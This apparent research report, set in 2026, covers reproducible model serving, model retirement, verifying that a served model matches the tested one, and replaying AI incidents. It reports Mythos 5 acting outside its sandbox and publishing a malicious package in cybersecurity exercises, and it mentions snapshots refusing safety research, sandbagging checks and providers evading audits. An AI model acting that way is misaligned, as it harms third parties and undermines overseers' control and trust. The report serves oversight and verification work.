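| Sampling settings and seed | They determine which token the sampler picks |
| Type of chip | Different types group additions differently and approximate some functions differently |
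| Versions of all software, including drivers and kernels | An update can change the order of addition |
| How the model is divided among chips | Combining partial results involves more additions |
| Batch size at every step | It can change which kernels run |
| Length and stage of each request in a mixed batch | Reading a prompt and writing an answer use different calculations |

Most of these entries stay the same for days or weeks. The batch size changes constantly, but logging it takes only one whole number per step, or roughly 500 for a 500-token answer. The company that runs the server could easily store these numbers, but a customer using the model through an API can't see them. Zhao and colleagues add that the software must tie the seed to the request and not to its position in the batch, or the request will get different random numbers if it moves.

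Investigators may no longer have the original type of chip by the time they need it. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding decision made by four types of Nvidia chip. A comparison of 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small Qwen model found no differences. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, and Cankaya expects it to need at least ten times as much computing. It therefore suits spot checks better than rerunning a month of traffic.

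### The cost of deterministic serving

The alternative to recording the batch is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines switched to these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

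The slowdown comes from giving up the fastest method for each batch size. Zhao and colleagues measured one step of text generation for 32 requests and found that batch-invariant kernels raised the time from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Across whole workloads, the kernels cut the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. Their system, CoRun, keeps most of the normal kernels and pads each batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, so the software always makes the same choices. It also processes each prompt separately. With CoRun, the same generation step took 32.6 milliseconds.

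The Chinese company DeepSeek reports much lower overhead. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company built batch-invariant kernels for the whole model. It wrote two versions of one important kernel that add numbers in the same order, so the server can use whichever suits the batch. The report calls the overhead "minimal", and "negligible" for the part of text generation those two versions handle. It gives no overall figure, so readers can't compare the overhead with the other measurements. DeepSeek wanted these kernels mainly to make debugging easier and to keep training consistent with serving.

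Xin and colleagues give the most recent figures, from November 2026. Their system finds the few choices that depend on the batch, fixes those, and leaves the fast kernels in place. It took 4–17% longer per token than normal software. The deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal. But keeping the slowdown to 4–17% requires tuning the system for the expected traffic. In one case, long documents took more than four times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents. The settings can also change the output, so they should be logged.

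A provider that does this engineering can probably now serve a model deterministically with a slowdown of less than a fifth. One that just switches on a standard deterministic mode may see a much larger slowdown and still get outputs that differ. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four gave matching outputs in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches, and one gave matching outputs in only 193 of 296 comparisons where only the batch changed. Splitting a long prompt into pieces and reusing calculations saved from an earlier request also caused mismatches.

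Qin and colleagues built their own system, with a computer-checked proof that it is deterministic. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it ran more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. Their definition of determinism requires only that the system repeat its output, so a system with a bug could meet it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### When exact copies matter

Bitwise reproducibility means that running a computation again gives exactly the same numbers. Distributional reproducibility is a weaker standard that requires each possible output to have the same probability but lets individual outputs differ between runs. Most testing needs only distributional reproducibility, although deterministic serving is designed to provide bitwise reproducibility.

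Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load, with the model set to always output the most likely token. Changing the load changed the text of 790 answers but the final result of only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the score alone would not have shown how often the text changed.

Always taking the most likely token also exaggerates the effect of rounding. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%, and a rounding error reverses their order. The model then picks a different token, and the rest of the answer may change with it. At a temperature of 1, each token would still turn up about 40% of the time. If rounding moved a model's failure rate from 0.100% to 0.101%, a test of 3,000 prompts could not detect the change. The bounds discussed earlier therefore still hold under ordinary numerical variation, provided that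 rounding is the only fault. The same is true of comparisons between versions, and of resampling, where an investigator replays a moment many times to see how often each continuation occurs.

Reproducing outputs exactly is more useful when the question concerns one particular output. For instance, an outsider can recompute an answer to check that a provider ran the promised model, and an exact match avoids any dispute about how much variation to allow. Exact reproduction also helps engineers find faults in a chip or a kernel. Anthropic would presumably have found its intermittent compiler bug faster in 2025 if it could have repeated a failing request exactly.

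Training can also require the same weights to give exactly the same output. When a company trains a model on the model's own answers, one program usually generates the answers and another recomputes their probabilities to adjust the weights. In a training run by Xin and colleagues, small mismatches between the two programs' probabilities accompanied a collapse in the average reward from 0.733 to 0.436. When the probabilities matched exactly, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

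### Research on retired models

A scientist checking a published result about a language model usually doesn't need identical outputs, because running the same weights on almost any working server would give about the same probabilities. With a closed model, only the company has the weights. If it retires the model and offers no other access, the scientist can't reproduce the probabilities even approximately.

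On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex by that Thursday. Codex was an early code-writing model (not the company's current coding agent of the same name), and about a hundred academic papers had used it, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that after researchers complained, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they could keep using the model.

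Model retirement now affects a large share of the research in some fields. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 uses of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. Closed commercial models accounted for 78% of the uses. In 42%, the company had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. At least 170 papers used the original GPT-5, which OpenAI plans to retire on 11 December 2026.

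After a model is withdrawn, the data in a paper about it survive, but nobody can ask the model anything new. If a paper reported that a withdrawn model gave unsafe advice about a drug in 4% of its answers, a later reader could not test whether the wording of the questions caused this, or whether the model also gave unsafe advice about a related drug. Johnson and Obradovich had this problem with their published study. After OpenAI withdrew the model text-davinci-003, readers could still inspect the study's data and code, but the two researchers could no longer resubmit their prompts.

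*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026), which recounts that case, documents another. Sarkar tested how consistently eight models could describe the structure of a prompt, all accessed through one commercial service. Within ten weeks, the service had withdrawn four of the eight. It had also withdrawn a DeepSeek model that had failed in all 27 logged attempts. In an early version of the study, Sarkar called that model inaccessible, but later suspected that the failures came from a 60-second time limit in the study's own software, which would have cut off any model that reasoned for longer. Because the service no longer offered the model, Sarkar could not test this explanation and withdrew the original claim.

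These were open-weight models, so someone could still run copies elsewhere, though not the exact service that Sarkar measured. Sarkar had kept 293 of the models' complete answers, and reanalysing them revealed several errors in the original analysis. Sarkar estimates that half the paper would have been impossible to check if the study had kept only its summary scores.

Keeping models available would not make all research reproducible. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models and seemed to have published everything needed. Incomplete or unusable code and data ruled out 13 of them. Of the other five, two seemed partly reproducible and none seemed fully reproducible. Retired models are one of several obstacles, but an author can't fix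 this one afterwards by publishing better code.

Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact version name of every model. They recommend open-weight models for work that others will need to repeat years later, with the weights archived alongside the paper. A company could achieve much the same for closed models by preserving old weights and giving researchers access. Wolfrath and colleagues themselves used a closed model, a snapshot of GPT-4o, to read the 61,077 abstracts in their study.

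## Is the model being served the one that was tested?

The case for testing a frozen model depends on people using the model that evaluators examined. But the developer may keep training after outside evaluators have finished, so the released weights differ from the tested ones. After release, whoever runs the model may also serve a cheaper or altered one under the same name, which researchers call model substitution.

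### Snapshots tested before release

To influence a release, outside evaluators have to start testing before it, sometimes before the developer has finished training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 when it looked for sabotage by Anthropic's models. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that the snapshot often refused to help with safety research, as did Sonnet 4.5. Souly and colleagues found much lower refusal rates in Opus 4.1, so this behaviour can differ a lot between versions. Applying the snapshot's refusal rate to the released Opus 4.5 therefore requires assuming that the last stage of training didn't change it much.

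Companies report some of these differences in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that its results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Outside evaluators get "different iterations of the model", which may or may not have had harmlessness training. Some of this mismatch is deliberate. A version without safety training is better for testing dangerous abilities because it shows what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals, but it can't be used to measure how often the released model refuses.

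Sometimes a developer combines results from several snapshots. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes that model's system card on a check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a version trained only to be helpful. An AI grader flagged suspicious cases, and researchers who reviewed them found no explicit sandbagging. If each of the four versions had supplied a quarter of the transcripts, only 250 would have come from the final snapshot. By the rule of three, 250 clean transcripts put an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of detectable sandbagging, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

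The same version name can also have more than one set of results. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than it tested at launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test differs from the one in its own system card, readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model, the test or the grading. OpenAI also corrected some of Astra's scores on health questions 19 days after publishing them, because it had run those tests with the wrong settings.

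Versions with similar names can behave very differently. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the institute tested Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anyone who judged Mythos 5.1 by the Mythos 5 results would have been too pessimistic, and with another pair of versions they could be too optimistic.

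The simplest remedy is for outside evaluators to repeat a sample of their tests on the released model through the public API. A few hundred prompts would reveal a large change in refusals, but not a small change in a rare behavior. Developers could also state in their system cards exactly which snapshot each outside group tested. Others could check that statement only if developers had a way to identify a set of weights without publishing it.

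### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 64-character hash, even for several hundred gigabytes of weights. If someone alters a single weight, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether their files are identical by comparing hashes.

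A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. With an open-weight model, a user can download the weights, compute the hash and compare it with the signed hash.

Hashes are also useful for closed models, because a hash does not reveal the weights. A developer could give evaluators a signed hash of the snapshot they are about to test, then publish the hash of the released weights. If the two matched, the developer would be on record as claiming that the weights had not changed. Evaluators with only API access couldn't verify that claim at the time, but an inspector with access to the company's files could do so years later. If the claim proved false, the signature would be evidence that the company had made it.

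A hash check is also stricter than most people need. Converting the weights to another number format changes the hash completely, even if the model gives almost the same answers afterwards. A changed hash shows only that the files differ, so somebody still has to measure how much the behaviour differs.

The bigger limitation is that a hash identifies only a stored file. A company could show inspectors the correct file and serve customers a different model.

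### Hardware attestation

Some chips can provide evidence of what they are running. They have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In outline, a check on a model would work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip.
2. When the server starts, the protected system computes hashes of the software and the weights as it loads them.
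3. A customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number and the hashes.
4. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the ones the developer published.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise the provider could get a report from a server running the tested model and send the customer's questions to another server.

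*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes attestation as a promising way to prove integrity. Attestation slows a model down much less than a mathematical proof of the computation would, but it needs particular hardware, and providers have to choose to offer it. Customers also have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key from a chip.

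An auditor also has to read the attested program's code. The program could load the right weights but pass one question in ten to another server. Every hash would still match, because this is the program that the provider said it would run.

### Tests that use only the returned text

Most customers have neither the weights nor an attested chip, so they have to work out from the answers whether they got the model they paid for.

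Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and they can save money by running a smaller or compressed model instead of the one that was tested. The usual method of compression is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, but it also cuts the number of values each weight can take from about 65,000 to 16. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, in which some companies' versions matched a reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time.

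A provider may also switch models openly. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Claude Fable 5 passed a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8, the user got a message saying so. Substitution means switching models without disclosure, and it isn't necessarily fraud. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider might redirect requests just because its servers are busy.

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai and colleagues told three models in their system prompts that they were Llama, from Meta, and the models generally identified themselves that way. Questions about size or compression got correct answers less than 5% of the time. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's normal output from that of a compressed copy. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98% accuracy at telling different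 models apart.

**Model equality testing** compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how often answers agree within each collection and how often they agree across the two:

MMD² = (average agreement within the reference answers) + (average agreement within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two)

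MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Two one-word answers agree if the words match. For longer answers, agreement is the number of positions at which both have the same token. Suppose that, when asked to flip a coin, a trusted model says "heads" 80% of the time and the provider's model says it 60% of the time. Two of the trusted model's answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Two of the provider's answers agree with probability 0.52, and one answer from each model agrees with probability 0.56. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.08. It would be zero if both models said "heads" equally often.

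Samples vary by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, computes MMD² again, and repeats this many times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester treats the two models as different.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin produced the best-known result from this method, which Bruckner (2026) cites in *One Token Is Enough*. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the reference weights. The result doesn't show why those 11 differed. When Karvonen and colleagues used another method to check five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, three diverged noticeably from the reference. Two of the three were using an older input format and system prompt, which probably explained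 much of the difference.

Model equality testing can also miss substitutions. Cai and colleagues used it to look for compressed copies of smaller models. Its power, the chance of detecting a real substitution, stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. The test was set to a 5% false alarm rate, so it usually flagged the compressed models hardly more often than it would have flagged the originals. Detection is harder still when a provider sends only some requests to a substitute, because the answers then look more like the reference.

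A dishonest provider could also recognise an audit. If the auditor uses well-known test questions, the provider can send those to the real model and everything else to the cheap one.

**Single-token fingerprints** need only very short answers. Bruckner asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favourite colour or a city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When Bruckner asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

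Each model completed ten tasks in each of four languages, producing 40 sets of answers. To compare two models, Bruckner calculated how far apart their answers were in each set, on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the average. An auditor accepts a provider's claim if the average is below a threshold. Bruckner summarises accuracy with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts substitutes. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 sets and 10.6% with eight sets, or about 120 questions.

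An error rate of 7.3% is low enough to pick out services for a closer look, but too high to justify an accusation. If 20 of 1,000 services were cheating, the test would flag about 18 or 19 of them and about 72 of the 980 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged services would be innocent. The 7.3% figure also makes the test look somewhat better than it is, because Bruckner calculated it by comparing two halves of the same set of answers for each honest model. Accuracy fell when the reference answers came from a different provider.

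Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical observation, not an accusation. The method leaves out models whose reasoning users can't switch off, and Bruckner has not yet tested whether rewording the questions changes the answers.

Fingerprints could help evaluators check whether the released model is the one they tested. They could ask the snapshot a few hundred of these questions during pre-release testing, then ask the released model the same ones. This would probably reveal a complete change of model, but it might miss a few more weeks of training, since two snapshots from one training run are likely to be much more alike than most of the pairs Bruckner compared.

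*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect providers that substitute another model only some of the time. Honest providers choose different temperatures, system prompts and other settings, usually without disclosing them. These choices tend to shift all the answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that the promised model would have been unlikely to write.

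The auditor runs a trusted copy of the promised model and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", the word "that" has a probability of 0.08 and a surprise of 2.5, while the average surprise of words drawn from that model is 1.2. For a whole answer, the auditor adds up the differences between actual and expected surprise, then divides by the standard deviation:

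z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Next, the auditor finds the temperature at which the z scores of all the answers center on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers whose z score is still above 3 and compares that count with a limit. To set the limit, the auditor generates answers from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 reasonable combinations of settings and chooses a number that none of the combinations exceeds. In the main tests, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

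Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9% of audits. They also simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, so about 20 answers in 200 came from the substitute. The test caught these providers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

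In the other three settings, where the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the promised model, the power was 42%, 33% and zero. When Qwen's developer served the older model and the answers were long, the power was only 7% even with 400 requests and a 25% substitution rate. This is a serious weakness for checking whether a developer is serving the exact version that evaluators tested, because the most likely alternative is a slightly older or newer version of the same model.

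API-TAIL also missed compression much of the time. Services using 4-bit weights nearly always passed when answers were short, and the Qwen services also passed when answers were long. This was partly by design, because Mei and colleagues had included some compressed copies among the acceptable configurations. They also had to allow for the penalties that some providers apply to repeated words, because otherwise the test raised false alarms about the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits.

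### Recomputing the answer with Token-DiFR

Checking is much easier when the provider cooperates. In Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR method, the provider reveals the random seed it used for an answer, or lets the customer choose it. A verifier with a trusted copy of the weights can then work out which tokens the model should have produced.

The software adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add identical noise, so they can pick different tokens only if their scores differ.

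Take the earlier example of "all" and "the", at a temperature of 1. A provider that is secretly using a compressed copy gets slightly different scores:

| | "all" | "the" | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from the shared seed | 0.3 | 0.8 | |
| Verifier's total, genuine weights | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | "the" |
| Provider's total, compressed weights | 1.35 + 0.3 = 1.65 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | "all" |

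The provider returns "all", but the verifier's expected token is "the". The score for this disagreement is the verifier's total for "the" minus its total for "all", which is 1.7 − 1.5, or 0.2. If the provider had returned "the", the score would have been zero.

Rounding can also make an honest provider disagree with the verifier, but usually only on near-ties, which get very low scores. If the noise for "the" had been 0.601, the verifier's totals would have been 1.5 and 1.501, and a disagreement would have scored 0.001. Rounding is a much less likely explanation for a score of 0.2. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on various chips.

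The verifier can feed the complete answer into the model and compute the scores for every position at once, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again one token at a time. It needs to check only a random sample of answers, because a provider that uses the wrong weights will probably use them for many answers.

For honest providers, typically more than 98% of tokens matched, though the rate ranged from 95% to 100% depending on the model, chips and software. With 4-bit weights, 92–93% matched. In 300 tokens, a verifier would therefore expect about six mismatches from a typical honest provider and more than 20 from one using 4-bit weights. The 4-bit model's mismatches also tended to have higher scores.

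Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered model scores higher than a batch from an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For 4-bit compression of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens, a page or less of text. It was 0.977 on a stricter version of the measure that allows a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and reached 1.0 with 1,000 tokens.

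Smaller changes took more text to detect. The verifier needed up to 10,000 tokens to reliably detect that the model's working memory, rather than its weights, had been compressed to 8 bits. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 went undetected even with 10,000 tokens when the verifier allowed for several types of chip, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the provider and verifier used the same type.

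Without the seed, a verifier can check only whether the answers are about as probable as they should be. A cheating provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature of its compressed model until their average probability matches what the verifier expects. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Token-DiFR also checks the sampler, so it might have caught faults like the ones Anthropic had in 2025. In one test, a simulated bug made the software pick 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the top few candidates. Token-DiFR detected this in Llama 3.1 8B with a moderate amount of text. To detect it in the larger Qwen model, the verifier had to give more weight to rare, large disagreements.

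Customers can run a version of the test today by setting the temperature to zero. This removes the sampling noise, so they don't need the provider's seed. But a provider could serve the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting. The full test requires the provider to share its seeds and sampling method. Karvonen and colleagues have not evaluated it on speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check.

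The verifier also needs the weights, so with a closed model, the developer or an auditor it trusts can check the developer's servers, but customers can't.

### Activation fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs

A compressed model usually picks the same token as the original, so a returned token reveals little about the calculation behind it. The thousands of internal values that the network computes for that token reveal much more. An activation fingerprint condenses these values into a few numbers, which the provider sends with the text. A verifier with the weights repeats the calculation and compares the results.

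In the version that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the fingerprints of two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999. Fingerprints need no shared seed, but the provider has to change its software and send extra data. Detecting 8-bit compression of the working memory almost perfectly took under half a byte per token when the chips matched, and up to 30 bytes per token when they didn't.

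A fingerprint proves that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the finished text through the genuine model and send genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would be pointless because the provider would still have to run the expensive model. That seems slightly too strong, since they also report that processing a finished text can be three to five times faster than writing it, so the provider could still save some money.

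A zero-knowledge proof would let customers check a closed model without trusting an auditor or seeing the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. Customers can check the proof without rerunning the model, and a provider that used other weights would have practically no chance of producing a valid one.

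These proofs take too long to generate for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds, or about 44 minutes, to prove one token from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 15 days. Another system, from 2024, needed 803 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. Newer systems may be faster, but keeping up with a conversation would require a speedup of thousands of times, and leading models are much larger than the ones tested here.

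The table compares the methods. Every method a customer could use alone, except attestation and the proofs, either requires the weights or relies on someone else's trusted copy.

| Method | What the checker needs | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | The file and the developer's signed hash | Which model is answering requests | Almost nothing |
| Hardware attestation | Special chips, published hashes and software that someone has examined | Anything outside the protected area; a compromised chip | Some loss of speed |
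| Model equality testing | Many answers from the provider and a trusted copy | Most compression of small models; occasional substitution | Many repeated requests |
| Single-token fingerprint | Short answers from the provider and a trusted copy | Probably nearby versions; models that always reason first | Usually under a cent, or a few cents for expensive models |
| API-TAIL | The weights and about 200 answers | Some substitution by the previous release; much compression | Under 16 cents and a few minutes on one chip |
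| Token-DiFR | The weights, the seed and the sampling method | Very small changes, unless the chips match | One fast pass over a sample of answers |
| Activation fingerprint | The weights and extra data from the provider | Whether the model wrote the text or only processed it | From under 1 to about 30 bytes per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A published commitment and a proof for each answer | Anything the proof does not cover, such as filters | Minutes of computing per token in 2024–25 |

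For an open-weight model, Token-DiFR looks like the best choice now, because it takes little compute and is hard to fool. For a closed model, attestation is the only method in the table that could soon let customers check the developer itself. Fingerprints can show whether a reseller's version resembles the developer's own service, but not whether that service uses the weights that evaluators tested.

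### If the weights keep changing

Each of these methods compares the model in service with a fixed reference, such as a file, a published hash or a set of recorded answers. If a model learned from its users every hour, even an honest provider would fail a strict check within an hour of the reference being made. A looser test such as API-TAIL, which sometimes can't distinguish a model from its previous release, would almost certainly miss an hour's learning, but it would also miss a dishonest change of the same size.

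The developer would need to keep a signed record of every update so that the model's identity could still be checked. Each entry could contain the time, a hash of the new weights, a hash of the data that produced the update, and the hash of the previous entry. Because each entry would include the previous one's hash, the developer couldn't alter an old entry without changing all the later ones. The developer would also have to label every answer with the version number of the model that produced it.

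The record would identify the weights, but a verifier using Token-DiFR would also need a copy of them. A model with 100 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving it every hour would add 4.8 terabytes a day. A large company could afford that much storage for one central model, and saving only small updates might take much less space. Storing the weights would be far harder if every customer's copy learned separately, as in Chan's scenario with 720,000 new sets of weights a day.

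Reference answers would also go out of date. Bruckner warns that auditors must collect new fingerprints whenever a model changes, and API-TAIL's auditors would have to generate new answers under all their configurations. Even with a complete record, a customer might learn only that an answer came from an untested version.

Proving that a served model is the one that was tested doesn't prove that it is safe. If customers had had perfect proof in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic was serving Mythos 5, they would have known they had the model its auditors had examined, but they still wouldn't have known about the recklessness those auditors had missed.

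Verifying the weights does not also verify the safeguards around them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so they would have the same hash and pass the same Token-DiFR check. A verifier would also need evidence about the safeguards to tell which of the two was running.

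## Replaying an incident on the archived model

A log of an AI incident records what a model did once. If investigators still have the weights, they can rerun the model many times from a chosen point in the log to find out whether the recorded action was typical and what might have prevented it. Two groups did this in 2026 with Mythos 5, which had acted against real people and companies during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had said in July that its models seemed to attack real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. After replaying the runs and studying them in other ways, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

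### What a replay needs

To replay a run, an investigator needs:

- the exact weights, which may belong to a checkpoint that nobody ever released
- the full transcript, including the model's reasoning
- the configuration, such as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the sampling settings
- everything the tools returned, because a website or server may reply differently today or may no longer exist

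A summary of a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full text. When AISI ran its replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained what looked like a refusal to continue. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, attribute these apparent refusals to the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator who saw only the summaries could have mistaken them for refusals by the model being replayed.

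The log of a long run also has to include any summaries the model worked from. When a transcript becomes too long for a model to take in, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The Mythos 5 run that worried Anthropic most had 1,881 actions and two compactions. An investigator who gave the model the complete original text would be giving it information it no longer had at the time.

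With all this in hand, a replay goes as follows:

1. Read the transcript and find the decision point, the last moment before the model commits itself to the harmful course.
2. Cut the transcript there.
3. Run the model from the cut many times and count how often it takes the harmful action. This is resampling, and it gives a baseline rate.
4. Change one piece of evidence before the cut, such as the wording of an instruction, and resample again.
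5. Compare the two rates.

In symbols, let A be the harmful action, h the history up to the cut, w the weights and c the configuration. If h′ is the edited history, the effect of the edit is

P(A | h′, w, c) − P(A | h, w, c)

The difference isolates the effect of the edit only if w and c are the same in both terms. For the baseline to describe the incident, w must also be the version that was running when it happened. Recomputing a past answer exactly would also require the seed and the batch sizes, but resampling doesn't need them because it estimates probabilities.

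Measuring the effect of an edit takes many replays. If the model takes the action in 45 of 100 replays before an edit and 42 of 100 after it, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the edit may have had no effect. To measure a 3-point effect with a standard error of 1.5 points, an investigator would need over 2,000 replays of each version.

The first step, reading the transcript to choose where the replay should start, can be the slowest. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software for reading long agent transcripts, using the example of an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. Investigators can ask a language model to label what happened in such a run, but they have so much freedom in choosing the labels and instructions that two teams might describe the same run differently and start the replay at different points.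 A replay that starts too late would show only what the model does after it has committed to a course of action.

### What Mythos 5 stated and what it did

In the 1,881-action run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tests whether the model had good reason to think so.

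The researchers showed each tool output from the run separately to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the matter in the other 27%.

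Part of this gap comes from the method, since the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. But that can't account for the 72%, where the original model did take a position, usually the opposite of the copies' conclusion. The copies and the original had the same weights, so the difference had to come from the rest of their context.

The same reasoning applies to a second test, in which Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. This figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. The runs that Anthropic investigated lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so if the weights had been updating every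 hour, nobody could have told whether the model's answers changed because of its context or because of the updates.

Anthropic then resampled from action 58, when the model was looking at what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to settle on its plan. In some replays, the researchers added signs that the surroundings were real, for instance by editing certificate information in a tool's output. At action 67, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model stated that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. At action 58, it acted outside the sandbox in roughly 74–89% of replays, and the added signs again had no clear effect on this.

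In the replays, only a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet made a difference. With that line, the model never used its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. These results count against a conclusion that a reader could easily have drawn from the original transcript, that the model attacked because it misjudged where it was and that better evidence would have stopped it.

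The researchers also reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing in the context. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model keeps doing what it has been doing, and saw the same pattern in two other incidents.

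Another explanation is that models are influenced more by whatever comes last. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because every extra turn both pushed the reminder further back and added more of the model's own activity. Filling the gap with unrelated text would help to tell them apart, and someone can still run that test as long as the weights are preserved.

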